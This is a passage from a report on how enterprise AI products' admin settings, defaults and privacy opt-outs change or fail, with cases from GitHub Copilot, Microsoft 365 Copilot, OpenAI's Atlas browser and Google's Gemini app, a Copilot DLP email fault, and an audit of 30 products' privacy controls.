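- code reviews for members without a Copilot license.

GitHub applies its stricter rule to the features it considers most sensitive. Its rules therefore treat exporting usage statistics as more sensitive than letting an agent edit code on a server, though a security team might well rank them the other way around.

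Suppose a bank's payments division turns off the cloud agent and its research division leaves it on. An engineer with a license from each can use the agent everywhere, including for payments work. The advantage of this permissive rule is that the engineer keeps the tool for research despite the payments division's decision. For a stricter result, the bank could set one policy for the whole enterprise, or the payments division could block the agent in its own repositories.

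### A license that leaves agent building on

Licenses can also undermine a control within a single organization. *We thought agents were off. Licensing proved us wrong*, a post on a blog about Microsoft's Copilot, describes a control in the Microsoft 365 admin center over who can access agents. The blogger's team realized that even with this set to "No users," employees might still be able to build an agent on the website of Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for creating agents.

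The blogger attributes this to how Microsoft packages features. A license contains many service plans, each enabling a particular capability. According to the post, the admin center's control hides the agent builder in both Teams and the Microsoft 365 Copilot app but leaves the Copilot Studio service plan active, so the administrator must also disable that plan in the license.

The evidence is modest because the post recounts an internal discussion and does not report a test in which an employee built an agent. Another administrator could still check the explanation by setting access to "No users" and then signing in to Copilot Studio with an ordinary employee's account.

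The blogger also writes that Microsoft adds new service plans over time and turns them on by default. The team therefore wrote a program that compares the organization's plans with an approved list every day, disables any new ones and reports them. This works because each new plan appears as an entry in the customer's tenant, where the customer's software can find it.

### The Atlas browser

Sometimes the new feature is an entire product, and most of the customer's existing controls do not apply to it. Atlas was a web browser from OpenAI with ChatGPT built in, including an agent that could carry out tasks on websites. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* described it as a beta for business customers. Organizations on the Business plan had it by default, while those on the Enterprise plan had to enable it.

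OpenAI was unusually direct about the limits. It told customers that controls elsewhere in their workspace did not automatically apply to Atlas unless the page listed them. The main protection that did apply was OpenAI's commitment not to train its models on Business or Enterprise content. The list of what was missing was longer:

- OpenAI's outside security attestations did not include Atlas.
- Enterprise rules on retention, storage and deletion might not cover browsing data, the browser's memories or the agent's activity.
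- Customers could not choose the region in which Atlas data stayed, restrict access by network address, or export activity logs.
- Administrators had only limited control over browser extensions and no way to hold Atlas at a particular version.

A single switch controlled agent mode in both ChatGPT and the Atlas browser, so an Enterprise administrator could not allow the agent in ChatGPT while blocking it in Atlas.

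The page was also inconsistent about sign-in controls. Many companies use single sign-on (SSO), which lets employees reach every application through one company login, and SCIM, a standard for automatically creating and removing accounts as people join and leave. OpenAI's list of missing controls included "No Atlas-specific SSO enforcement or SCIM provisioning and deprovisioning." But in the FAQ lower down, OpenAI answered "Yes" when asked whether customers could enforce single sign-on, SCIM or role-based permissions.

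Both statements about single sign-on could be true, because Atlas may have had no login rules of its own and used those of the customer's ChatGPT workspace, as the FAQ explained. But the FAQ gave no such explanation for SCIM. On permissions, the list included only control over who could sign in, while the FAQ said administrators could also control browser memories. A company could not have confirmed from this page whether a departing employee would lose access to Atlas.

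The instructions for enabling Atlas conflicted too. In one place, OpenAI told Enterprise customers to use a switch in their workspace settings. In another, it told them to ask their account team to put them on a list.

OpenAI has since shut down Atlas. TechRadar's *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year* reported the July 2026 announcement. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave August 9 as the day Atlas would stop working and directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. OpenAI advised administrators to check whether those products were available in their workspace, but the notice did not explain which of the controls missing from Atlas the replacements had. Administrators who had studied the Atlas list had to review two new products from scratch.

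### Does early access give customers a choice?

Vendors have a reasonable case for releasing products before every control is ready. Some customers have little sensitive data and would rather have the product now. Those with stricter needs can wait, as long as the vendor states the product's limits. OpenAI told customers to keep regulated, confidential and production data out of Atlas, and to treat the browser as out of scope if they required any control it listed as missing. Early users can also tell a vendor which controls to build first.

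This argument works well when a feature is off by default. An Enterprise customer had to act before anyone could sign in to Atlas with a company account, which gave its administrator an occasion to read the page. According to GitHub, the Copilot cloud agent is also off for business customers until an administrator enables it.

The argument is much weaker for features that are on by default. On the Business plan, employees could use Atlas before the administrator had heard of it, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* shows that those users had agent mode in preview from launch day. Employees opening the new browser needed to follow the warning about confidential data, but it was on a help page for administrators.

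In March 2025, business customers could use agent mode in code editors only if an administrator had opted in to preview features. By November, GitHub was describing agent mode as enabled for all users and adding a policy on its website to turn it off. GitHub initially set this policy to "Enabled", explaining that it wanted to prevent disruption. That was a fair concern, since developers had come to rely on the feature by then. But the longer a feature is on, the more disruptive it is for an administrator to turn it off, so a default can settle the decision before the customer makes one. Throughout that period, exclusions did not cover agent mode.

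Administrators also need consistent documentation to make an informed choice. In January 2026, an administrator deciding whether to allow agent mode could have found one page stating that it did not support exclusions and another stating that, in Visual Studio, it could not open excluded files. Atlas customers could find conflicting answers about SCIM on a single page. Careful reading doesn't resolve such conflicts, so the customer still has to ask the vendor or run a test.

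Customers may get more control over defaults. GitHub already has an enterprise policy that sets whether new AI models are on or off by default, and it has announced a similar one for generally available features. Choosing "off" would give administrators time to check a new feature before employees use it. It would not extend existing restrictions to that feature, so administrators would still have to find out which ones apply before turning it on.

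## How can a setting change its meaning after it is chosen?

A vendor can change what a setting covers long after an administrator has chosen it. Marlow's 90-day retention limit was an invented example, but vendors made several real changes of this kind in 2025 and 2026.

### A feature leaves the setting

Microsoft 365 administrators who don't want employees to use Copilot agents can set access to "No users." From December 15, 2025, that setting no longer fully removed Researcher and Analyst, two agents included with every Microsoft 365 Copilot license. Microsoft's *Decoupling admin controls for agents on/off from Researcher and Analyst* (2025), administrator notice MC1185442, explains that both would stay available through the tools in Copilot Chat and disappear only from the left navigation menu and the list of agents that employees can @ mention. An administrator who signed in as an employee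 and glanced at the menu could easily conclude that the setting still worked.

Administrators can also block individual agents in an inventory of the agents in their tenant, and Microsoft kept those blocks in force. Researcher and Analyst therefore stayed blocked in organizations that had blocked them by name. The broader "No users" setting no longer covered them, because a broad setting depends on how the vendor defines its terms, and Microsoft had stopped treating these two products as ordinary agents.

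Microsoft attributed the change to customer feedback and called the two agents part of Copilot Chat's "core default experience." The change makes sense for customers who had turned agents off to keep employees from using unvetted ones and never meant to remove tools that came with the license. But the setting no longer works for customers who had used it to block all agents.

### A setting disappears

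Administrators had also lost a more precise control over Researcher and Analyst. In Topedia Blog's *Explained for Copilot Agents*, the systems engineer Tobias Asböck writes that when Microsoft released the two agents in June 2025, administrators could choose which users and groups received them. Microsoft later disabled those options, and everyone with a Copilot license can now use both agents. The console may still show assignments from that summer, even if they list only a few users, but administrators can't change them.

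Asböck assumed for several months that this was a bug, until Microsoft's support staff told him it was intended. They advised customers either to block such an agent for everyone or to take away whatever an individual user needs to run it. Researcher and Analyst require a Copilot license, so a company can no longer give an employee Copilot without Researcher unless it blocks Researcher for all employees.

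Consumers have lost settings too. In March 2025, as it introduced its AI assistant Alexa+, Amazon removed an option that let Echo owners choose not to send it their voice recordings. Vendors often promise to preserve customers' explicit choices, but they can't do so once they remove the option.

### Several settings become one

On August 28, 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that it would combine Copilot Chat on its website, Copilot Chat in its mobile app, and the cloud agent into one product. A single policy would replace the separate ones, and the product would be on by default. Anyone who opted out would lose Copilot on both the website and the mobile app.

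Replacing three on/off policies with one reduces the possible combinations from eight to two. The six mixed combinations disappear, including a sensible one that let employees ask questions in chat but not hand tasks to the cloud agent. Business customers may well have had that combination without choosing it, because GitHub had kept the cloud agent off for them until an administrator enabled it. GitHub did not explain how it would treat customers with mixed settings. It asked administrators to review the new policy before September 28 and confirm that it reflected what they wanted.

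The merger would also extend how long GitHub keeps website chats, from 28 days to the life of the account, because they would move to the system that stores the cloud agent's sessions. The company described this as aligning chat with the existing agent. An administrator who leaves Copilot on to keep chat would also accept the longer retention period, even though the policy is about access.

In the German trade article *Copilot-Umbau*, Cornelißen (2026) called the merger a simplification for administrators but treated the longer retention as a data protection issue. He advised companies to record the longer retention in their deletion plan, which sets out when they erase each kind of data. A plan that lists 28 days for these chats would become wrong on the day of the switch.

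GitHub said only that the switch would come "no earlier than" September 28, and evidence from October is mixed on whether it had happened. On October 25, GitHub's policy page still described separate controls for website chat and the cloud agent. A day later, GitHub (2026) listed the website, the mobile app and the cloud agent as separate places to use a new model. But on October 28, GitHub (2026) announced that users could start a cloud session in one product and continue it in others, including the website and the mobile app. The combined product should allow this, but products can also share sessions without sharing a policy.

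In August, the new policy appeared in Copilot's settings as "Copilot cloud agent (coming soon)," so a change in that label would suggest that the merger has reached an administrator's tenant. Administrators can also look for a website chat more than 28 days old. If one is still there, the old limit no longer applies to it, but if they find none, GitHub may still hold copies that users can't see.

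### Unset comes to mean on

Many settings have a third state besides on and off, in which nobody has made a choice. GitHub calls such a setting unconfigured. In November 2025, GitHub treated this state as a restriction. If an enterprise left a policy unconfigured, the matching policy in its organizations would default to "Disabled" and remain restricted until an enterprise administrator explicitly enabled or delegated it (GitHub, 2025). An administrator who wanted a feature off could therefore reasonably leave its policy unconfigured.

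In 2026, GitHub adopted the opposite default, beginning with AI models. Its *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026), published on July 29, introduced a policy for generally available models that nobody had configured. The policy was on by default. For 28 days, administrators could set it without affecting any model, and from August 26 the unconfigured models would follow it. GitHub's *Global model policy generally available* (2026) added that enforcement would reach enterprises at different times through September 1.

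Whether employees get a particular model now depends on these rules:

1. If an administrator has explicitly enabled or disabled the model, that choice stands.
2. If nobody has chosen, the model stays off if it is still in preview, if its weights are public, or if GitHub's data retention agreement does not cover it.
3. Any other model follows the default policy, except where an enterprise has restricted itself to models that meet certain government security or data location requirements.

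GitHub labels each model in the last group "Delegate to default policy." These models follow the policy's current setting, so an administrator who changes the policy changes the setting for all of them at once.

According to GitHub's *About default availability of Copilot models*, every newly released model starts unconfigured. An administrator who disabled each unwanted model would therefore still receive the next new model automatically. To prevent that, the administrator also has to turn off the default policy, either for the whole enterprise or only in organizations with stricter requirements.

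GitHub announced a similar policy for features on September 24, to take effect on October 22. According to Digital Matters' *GitHub Copilot Default Enablement* (2026), administrators could choose "Enabled," "Disabled" or "Let organizations decide," and anyone who didn't choose got "Enabled." The policy covers generally available features, Copilot code review and the use of MCP servers, but not preview features or a setting that stores local sessions in the cloud.

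Including MCP matters most for security because it can extend Copilot's reach beyond an organization's code. Convective's *GitHub Copilot Defaults Flip Oct 22* advises companies never to leave the MCP setting to a default. It also recommends "Disabled" as the overall choice for companies without a process for reviewing new AI features. Convective is a consultancy that sells help with such settings, but a company gives up little by following the advice, because an administrator can still enable features one at a time.

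The feature policy may not have taken effect on schedule. Three days after the announced date, GitHub's policy page still stated that the policy "will become active soon," so either the rollout was late or the page was out of date.

The new defaults change what "unconfigured" means, even for administrators who left a feature unconfigured to keep it off. The records don't distinguish them from administrators who never noticed the feature. Unconfigured settings may be common, since users of server software leave most settings at their defaults. If Copilot's administrators do the same, the change affects most customers. Administrators can protect against this by explicitly choosing "Disabled" even when a feature is already off, since GitHub has promised to preserve explicit choices.

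### The same switch admits more data

A setting can also stay on while the data it covers grows. Microsoft 365 Copilot's Enhanced Personalization setting is on by default, and administrators have been able to control it since May 2025. It covered Copilot's memory and recommendations based on that memory. The memory learns a user's needs and preferences from sources such as past Copilot chats and the user's job profile.

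Topedia Blog's *Microsoft Copilot now uses work content for Enhanced Personalization* (October 2026) reported that Microsoft was adding a third part, Work Insights, to Enhanced Personalization for premium Copilot users. Work Insights draws on Teams chats, Outlook emails, meeting transcripts, data from connected services and other work content. Administrators can turn Enhanced Personalization off for everyone or for a chosen group, but they can't keep the memory of Copilot chats while refusing the use of email.

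Suppose an administrator reviewed the setting in 2025, decided that learning from Copilot chats was acceptable, and left it on. That setting now also lets Copilot learn from private messages between colleagues. If the administrator had turned it off, the new use would be blocked too.

According to the blog, Microsoft says the data is used only to make Copilot more useful to the person it concerns, and that other users don't see it. Copilot could already search a user's work content to answer a question. Now it also draws conclusions from that content and keeps them, which may matter to employees even if no colleague sees them.

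After switching personalization off for a test group, a blogger asked Copilot what it knew about him from his work content. Copilot still answered with work data but left out the saved memory. An administrator who expected no answer at all would have mistaken this for an enforcement failure. The setting also takes a few hours to update, and Copilot needs more time to stop using what it had stored.

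### Changes that restrict more

Vendors also change settings in the customer's favor. For example, when GitHub extended file exclusions to the CLI and the Copilot app, existing rules began to cover those tools without any action by administrators.

In November 2025, GitHub also tightened its treatment of unconfigured policies, though it was fixing a fault rather than changing the policies' scope. The fault had sometimes let organizations enable a policy that their enterprise had left unconfigured. GitHub prevented this from then on but left already enabled policies in place to avoid disrupting organizations' work. Once an organization disabled such a policy, it needed the enterprise's permission to turn it back on.

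When GitHub tightened the rule, organizations kept features that they should not have been able to enable, and when it loosened the rule with the 2026 defaults, existing customers received models that they had never enabled. GitHub respected explicit choices in both cases, but this principle favors availability because, under a restrictive default, enabling a feature takes an explicit choice and keeping it off does not.

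GitHub has followed the exceptions to the new defaults in at least one case. In November 2026, it added Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model that requires data retention, and left it off for business customers until an administrator turned it on (GitHub, 2026).

### How much notice customers got

The announced notice periods were all about a month, except the one for Microsoft's revision. The last column gives the chance that a company reviewing vendor notices every 91 days would hold a review during the notice period, assuming the vendor's dates are unrelated to the company's.

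| Change | Notice | Earliest effect | Days | Chance of a quarterly review in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher and Analyst, first notice | November 12, 2025 | December 15, 2025 | 33 | 36% |
| Researcher and Analyst, revised text | December 4, 2025 | December 15, 2025 | 11 | 12% |
| GitHub's default for models | July 29, 2026 | August 26, 2026 | 28 | 31% |
| GitHub's merged policy | August 28, 2026 | September 28, 2026 | 31 | 34% |
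| GitHub's default for features | September 24, 2026 | October 22, 2026 | 28 | 31% |

A quarterly review would therefore miss each of these changes more than half the time. A monthly review would catch most of them but would still miss Microsoft's revised text about two times in three.

The figure of 33 days also makes Microsoft's conduct look better than it was. In the revised notice, Microsoft wrote only that it had "updated the content" and did not say what had changed. With 11 days left, a customer who had planned around the November version had to compare the two texts to find out whether the plan still held. The notice expired on February 14, 2026, and is no longer active in the Message Center, where Microsoft posts such announcements, so an administrator who took over the job that spring would have had to find the change some other way.

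Where a notice appears matters as much as how long the notice period is. GitHub announced the longer chat retention in the last of four points about the merger, in a post about "policies and billing." But for the feature default, it put a banner on the settings page showing how many eligible policies were still unconfigured. An administrator who visited the page for any reason during those 28 days would have seen how much was about to change.

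### The vendors' case

New models arrive so often that approving each one takes effort. GitHub added two to Copilot in a single weekly release in November 2026. Under the old rule, employees could wait for a better model because a busy administrator hadn't opened the settings page. GitHub presented the new default as a way to spare administrators that task, with one control for customers who need stricter governance. It also excluded models with different data terms, which suggests it had considered which additions administrators would most want to judge.

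The argument is persuasive for a newer model that works under the same terms as the last one. It is weaker for MCP servers, which can give Copilot access to new places, and for retention, because longer storage gives the customer no additional function. Merging policies saves administrators effort only if they wanted the same setting for each product.

A vendor could also apply a new default only to new customers, or require existing customers to pick one before anything changes. Either approach would provide most of the benefit without reinterpreting old choices. GitHub has considered something similar, writing in August that it might make the default for models a required decision and remove the "Delegate to default policy" state, so that every policy would reflect "an explicit, intentional choice rather than an inferred one."

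### Checking new features against a record of consent

Kochar and colleagues hold that a vendor should not add AI to a user's environment unless the user has actually decided to add it, and they specifically rule out enabling AI features automatically through a software update. Their prototype productivity assistant therefore keeps a versioned record of the tool categories the user has approved.

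The check on each tool call looks up the tool's category in that record. The two tools added in the update fell under communication and analytics, which the user had not approved. The check also stopped one of them, the behavior tracker, from starting by itself in the background, because the check applies to calls the platform initiates as well as those that serve a user's request.

Such a record would have changed the outcome of some of the cases above. If GitHub kept one for each customer, a feature nobody had configured would have no entry and would stay off. A company that had approved chat but not the cloud agent would keep that combination after a merger, because the record would list the two separately.

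The prototype would not detect some other scope changes. If its record had an entry for "personalization," Copilot could start learning from email without leaving the approved category. Detecting that would require a record of the data sources behind each feature. The prototype's record also contains no retention periods, so a change from 28 days to the life of an account would not trigger a question. No record can restore an option that the vendor has removed.

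The main design choice is therefore how finely to divide the categories. Broad categories let a vendor add a great deal under an old approval, but if they are narrow, every release brings new requests, and people may begin to approve them without reading. Kochar and colleagues warn against repeating the flood of cookie banners on the web and call for user studies, which they have not yet done for these controls. In a company, an administrator could answer once for all employees, which would reduce the number of requests but leave the decision with someone who may not use the product.

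The researchers built their prototypes on MCP and a related protocol for communication between agents. Neither has a standard field for privacy preferences, so they put the preferences in a general-purpose field. When the agent runs on a user's own machine, the user can inspect what it does. In a cloud service, the vendor would run the check, keep the record and decide which category a new tool belongs to. The customer would still have to trust the vendor on all of this, or test the product again after each release.

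## What happens when a feature breaks a rule that covers it?

A customer can read every notice and help page and still be unprotected if the product fails to apply a block that its documentation promises. The best-documented recent example is a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Microsoft tracked as CW1226324. In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarized confidential emails that customers had put off limits through DLP policies.

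### How a DLP policy should keep labeled email from Copilot

In the design that Microsoft documents, the block works as follows:

1. An employee labels an email "Confidential."
2. An administrator creates a DLP policy for Copilot, with a rule that names this label and the action "Prevent Copilot from processing content."
3. Someone asks Copilot a question. Copilot runs with that person's permissions, so it can find only what the person could open anyway.
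4. The software compares the label on each item with the rule. If they match, Copilot may cite the item but must not access its content or use it in the answer.
5. Copilot answers from the remaining items and tells the user that it left some content out because of the organization's policy.

If the label check works, the language model should never receive the text. The protection therefore doesn't depend on the model obeying an instruction.

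At first, the policy covered files but not email. In June 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it would extend the policy to labeled emails, in preview that month and in general release from August. Administrators with existing policies would get this protection automatically.

### The fault in Sent Items and Drafts

*Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), a post on the administrator blog Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, quotes Microsoft's explanation that a "code issue" let Copilot pick up items in Outlook's Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. The fault did not appear to affect other folders. But sent emails often include the messages they answer, so TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* presumed that Copilot had also reached some incoming mail.

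Tony Redmond, the blog's lead author, questioned how Microsoft tests its software before release. He thought the Sent Items folder would have been easy to check, since confidential messages normally go there when sent.

Customers discovered the fault, but Microsoft has not named them. The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* reconstructed Microsoft's response from a log of its alerts. CPO Magazine and TechInformed reported on later stages.

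| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 21 | Customers first report the fault | Microsoft 365 for IT Pros |
| February 3 | Microsoft issues an advisory, identifies a code issue and starts deploying a patch within three hours of logging the problem | The Stack |
| February 10 | Microsoft tells customers that the fix is rolling out | Microsoft 365 for IT Pros |
| February 18 | The news site BleepingComputer brings the fault to public attention | CPO Magazine |
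| February 19 | Microsoft is still waiting for the fix to reach the remaining affected environments | The Stack |
| February 20 | The fix has reached most affected environments | TechInformed |
| February 24 | Microsoft's next update is due, by which time it expects to have fixed the problem fully | Microsoft 365 for IT Pros |

According to the log, the first patch went out two weeks before BleepingComputer's report. This is evidence against the suggestion in Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization* that Microsoft sped up the fix only after the press noticed. The slow parts were the 13 days between the first customer reports and the advisory, and the more than two weeks the fix took to reach most customers.

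### What administrators could have seen

Until February 3, an administrator had little chance of noticing the fault. Microsoft later said that customers' policies had stayed intact, so the console presumably still showed the rule as active. Microsoft supports alerts for this type of policy, but the rule normally has to detect a match first. If Copilot skipped the check for these two folders, it probably triggered no alert. During the 2025 preview, the email rule supported neither alerts nor audit records.

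Employees could have noticed that Copilot was summarizing an email it should have withheld, but only if they knew about the rule, remembered the email's label and recognized that the summary broke the rule.

Microsoft's first alert to administrators was mildly worded. According to The Stack, it described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages," which could have meant that the summaries were inaccurate. Microsoft also classed the incident as an advisory, a category that Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* described as typical of problems with limited scope or impact.

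Even Redmond, who writes about Microsoft 365 for a living, learned of the problem from a reader's comment, although the advisory listed his tenant among those affected. By the time he tested Copilot with a labeled message, the fix had arrived and Copilot withheld the content.

Microsoft has since made working blocks easier to recognize. In July 2026, it replaced several messages with one standard notice that an organizational policy had restricted some content (Microsoft, 2026). *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (Redmond, 2026) describes a further change that lets an organization choose where the notice's link leads. Neither change reveals a failed block, because Copilot shows no notice when it wrongly uses an email, just as it shows none when no rule applies.

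### What Microsoft has disclosed

Microsoft disclosed the two folders, the general cause and the progress of the fix, but not when the fault began or how many customers or emails it affected. Redmond wanted to know whether the flaw had always existed or came with a later change, and he called on Microsoft to publish a post-incident report. Microsoft does not appear to have published one.

Customers first reported the fault on January 21. The Stack noted that Microsoft's alerts left it unclear whether a faulty update was also released that day. The fault can't have begun before June 2025, when the policy first covered email. Copilot could therefore have been failing to apply the rule in these folders for anywhere from a few days to about seven months before the first report.

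Without that date, a company that wanted to know which confidential emails Copilot had processed would not know whether to search a few weeks of records or more than half a year of them. It might also find no DLP records for the preview months.

### Did it matter if nobody saw anything new?

In a statement given to several news outlets, Microsoft said the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see" and that its access controls and data protection policies had remained intact. But it acknowledged that Copilot, which is designed to exclude protected content, had not behaved as intended.

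The point about authorization is plausible. Copilot searches with the user's own permissions, and Microsoft described the affected emails as ones the user had written, so the harm was probably much smaller than if Copilot had shown one employee's mail to another. Redmond made a similar allowance for drafts, which their author has not yet shared, but he held that Copilot should still obey the policy.

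The statement that no one gained unauthorized access, however, is a weak defense of the DLP rule, because it would have been true even if the rule had never worked. Permissions already keep Copilot away from anything the user can't open. The rule is for items that the user may read but Copilot may not process, so its failure alone can't give anyone unauthorized access.

The claim that the policies "remained intact" is true only of the stored settings, which were not enforced for labeled emails in the two folders.

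Microsoft promoted the rule as a way to exclude sensitive content "from being used by M365 Copilot." Its documentation gives the example of a company that wants to keep personal data covered by European privacy law out of Copilot's summaries. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) likewise treats the incident as a failure to enforce a policy, even though users saw only content they could already open.

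Some organizations pass the vendor's promise on to their own staff. In a policy on Copilot, the NHS, Britain's public health service, tells employees that the assistant can access everything they have permission to view except documents labeled "Official Sensitive." This fault did not affect documents, but the policy shows how heavily an organization can rely on a label. Similarly, a law firm might promise a client that no AI system will process the client's correspondence. The firm would break that promise if Copilot summarized one of the emails, even if only the lawyer who wrote the email read the summary.

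Permissions are also a weaker safeguard than Microsoft's reply implies. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports that security experts worry about how much employees turn out to have permission to see. This hardly matters for a person's own sent mail. But a label rule would be most useful when an employee has access to a file by mistake. If a similar fault affected files on a shared site, Copilot could summarize a layoff plan for such an employee, who would never have found it alone.

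### Agents that stayed available

Reports from 2025 describe another enforcement failure in Copilot, though the evidence is weaker. According to Microsoft's documentation, the "No users" setting meant that nobody in the organization could access agents. Digital Watch's *Copilot policy flaw allows unauthorized access to AI agents* reports that administrators found employees could still install some agents despite this setting, and that the only fix was to block each agent separately. NCC-CSIRT's *Microsoft Copilot Agent Policy Let Any Users Access AI Agents*, a notice from the security team of Nigeria's communications regulator, dates the problem to after Microsoft released 107 agents in May 2025.

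Digital Watch mentions no response from Microsoft. Joshua Berkowitz's *Microsoft Copilot Agent Policy Flaw*, published that September, reports that Microsoft confirmed a flaw, fixed it by August and notified customers. Berkowitz relies on a security news site and describes a somewhat different problem, in which employees could use agents that administrators had restricted to particular people. The two reports may therefore concern separate faults, and Microsoft does not appear to have published a full account of either.

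An agent can be available under "No users" without there being a fault. It could be Researcher or Analyst, which have been outside that setting since December 2025, or an agent that an employee built through a Copilot Studio license.

Microsoft did publish its own account, *Classic Outlook Copilot Chat appears available for GCC-M users* (2025), of a smaller failure affecting customers in one of its government clouds. Administrators had removed employees' Copilot licenses or blocked the Copilot app, but Copilot Chat still appeared at the side of the older Outlook program for Windows. The chat continued to obey a separate setting on web search. Microsoft scheduled the fix for July 8, 2025 and expected to complete a related service update by July 11. This failure was easy to spot because the icon was on the screen, whereas the email fault had no visible sign.

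### What a few reported faults can show about frequency

The few known cases all come from Microsoft and GitHub, which Microsoft owns. The GitHub fault, which the company fixed in November 2025, had let organizations enable features their enterprise had not allowed. No comparable fault at another vendor seems to have attracted wide coverage in the second half of 2026.

This is poor evidence that Microsoft's controls fail more often than other vendors'. Redmond puts the number of paid Microsoft 365 Copilot seats at 15 million, so many people could run into a fault. Microsoft also gives its service problems reference numbers, outside websites copy its notices, and specialists such as Redmond write about them. A vendor with fewer customers and no public notices could have just as many failures that never become known.

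Incident databases can have the same bias. The OECD's AI incident database has an entry for the email fault, *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), which is dated February 18. BleepingComputer reported the fault that day, 15 days after Microsoft's advisory and four weeks after the first customer complaints. Without the press report, the database might never have included the fault.

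A failure becomes public only if someone notices it, that person reports it, and the vendor or the press publishes it. If each of these three steps has an even chance, one failure in eight becomes public, and four public cases would suggest about 32 failures. If each step has a one-in-five chance, one failure in 125 becomes public, and the same four cases would suggest about 500. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so the public cases give a minimum number of failures but no useful maximum.

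The chance of discovery also depends on how many tenants a fault affects. If each affected tenant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing and reporting a fault in a given month, a fault in 10,000 tenants has a 63 percent chance of producing at least one report that month, compared with 1 percent for a fault in 100 tenants. Publicly known faults will therefore tend to be widespread, while a fault that depends on an unusual combination of settings could last for years.

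Vendors and customers both contribute to the undercount. Microsoft fixed another Copilot fault, which left gaps in audit logs, without notifying customers, according to Cybersecurity News' *Copilot Vulnerability Breaks Audit Logs and Access Files Secretly for Hackers*. Customers may check only that a rule exists. Bertram (2026), in *Fix Purview DLP Paste to Browser Blocks on AI Sites*, a guide to a different DLP rule that stops employees from pasting sensitive data into AI websites, warns that a rule that never fires looks the same in a list of policies as one that works.

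The email fault shows that a documented rule at a major vendor can fail on emails in one of the most ordinary locations, and that an expert whose own tenant is affected can miss it. The fault could also provide some evidence of how long such failures go unnoticed, if Microsoft disclosed when it began. If an update in mid-January caused it, customers noticed within days. If it dates from June 2025, a rule in a product with millions of users failed for about seven months before anyone is known to have reported it.

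## What do opt-outs from training and retention leave out?

A data-use opt-out usually stops only one use of a conversation. Few vendors promise that turning off model training will also stop them from reading, analyzing or keeping the chat, though users may assume it does. Most of these gaps are therefore coverage gaps. A vendor that keeps an opted-out chat for years may be doing exactly what its help page describes, whereas Microsoft's software broke a documented rule in the email fault.

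### What a vendor can do with a chat

After answering a question, a vendor can do at least seven things with the conversation:

- train or fine-tune its AI models on it;
- analyze it to improve the product, for example by studying which features people use;
- have employees or contractors read it;
- check it for abuse and security threats;
- store it;
- personalize later answers with it;
- use it to choose or measure advertising.

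Google, for example, spreads these uses over several settings in its Gemini app. The main data setting, "Keep activity," is on by default for adults, according to Google. The table is based on Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the questions and answers published with it, as of October 26, 2026.

| Use of a chat | Setting | Effect of turning the setting off |
|---|---|---|
| Training AI models | Keep activity | Google stops, unless the user sends feedback |
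| Human review to improve services | Keep activity | Google stops, unless the user sends feedback |
| Human review for safety | None | Google does this regardless |
| Making anonymized data to improve services | None | Google does this regardless |
| Storage | Keep activity | 72 hours instead of the default 18 months |
| Training on voice recordings and live video | A separate setting, off by default | Google stops, unless the user sends feedback |
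| Personalization from past chats | Memory | Gemini stops drawing on them |
| Advertising | None | Google says it does not use chats to show ads |

The Keep activity setting also controls functions that have little to do with training. When it's off, Gemini can't connect to Google Workspace or carry out tasks in a remote browser. Anyone who wants those functions on a personal account must leave the setting on, which also permits training.

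Vendors could offer separate controls for more uses of data. In one of the prototypes by Kochar and colleagues, a patient asks an assistant about a blood pressure reading. If she hasn't set any preferences, the conversation also goes to an analytics log, a training dataset and a drug advertising platform. She can refuse each use separately, and the assistant gives the same answer even if she refuses all three.

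Another of their prototypes shows how an opt-out can limit logging by some companies but not others. An agent researches a phone on eight publishers' websites and sends the user's opt-out preference with every request. Publishers that honor it stop logging the requests, but the AI provider's log stays almost unchanged. That log records which publishers the agent contacted, in what order and with what questions.

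Advertising can also involve data from outside the chat. OpenAI runs ads in ChatGPT and says that advertisers receive neither conversations nor memories. But Kochar and colleagues point out that advertisers can install an OpenAI script on their own websites, which sends data on page views and purchases to OpenAI. Opting out of training on chats doesn't affect that data.

### What 30 products let people refuse

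Kochar and colleagues audited 30 AI products in October 2026. They started with 22 companies: the ten largest technology companies, the ten most valuable AI companies on a Forbes list, and two other makers of popular chatbots. Four had no suitable product, which left 18.

An AI model gathered the privacy policies, help pages and developer documentation for each product. A separate AI agent rechecked the pages, and the researchers then reviewed them all. They listed every documented way for a user, administrator or developer to stop or limit a data practice or AI behavior. This produced 788 settings and actions of 32 types, including these:

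| Control | Products that document it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Delete data | 27 of 30 | 90% |
| Turn off or limit memory | 18 of 28 | 64% |
| Stop the vendor from keeping what the user submits | 19 of 30 | 63% |
| Opt out of model training | 18 of 29 | 62% |
| Set how long the vendor keeps data | 16 of 30 | 53% |
| Opt out of sale or sharing for ads | 14 of 29 | 48% |
| Opt out of ad personalization | 10 of 23 | 43% |
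| Opt out of analytics or product improvement | 7 of 29 | 24% |
| Opt out of human review | 6 of 30 | 20% |

The totals differ because some controls don't apply to some products. At least 11 products documented a way to refuse training but not analytics or product improvement. At least 12 documented a way to refuse training but not human review.

The sample is small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. With the researchers' statistical method, the 95 percent confidence intervals are about 44 to 77 percent for a training opt-out and 10 to 37 percent for a human review opt-out.

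A vendor that never trains on customers' data does not need to offer an opt-out, so a missing one is not always a problem. An existing opt-out can be hard to interpret, because the documentation stated the default for only 40 percent of the controls.

The audit covered only documentation, so checking whether a vendor actually kept someone's data out of training requires other methods. The researchers worked from the United States and may have missed pages that require a login and terms in enterprise contracts. They may have undercounted the controls available to large customers and to people in other countries.

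### How long vendors keep "temporary" chats

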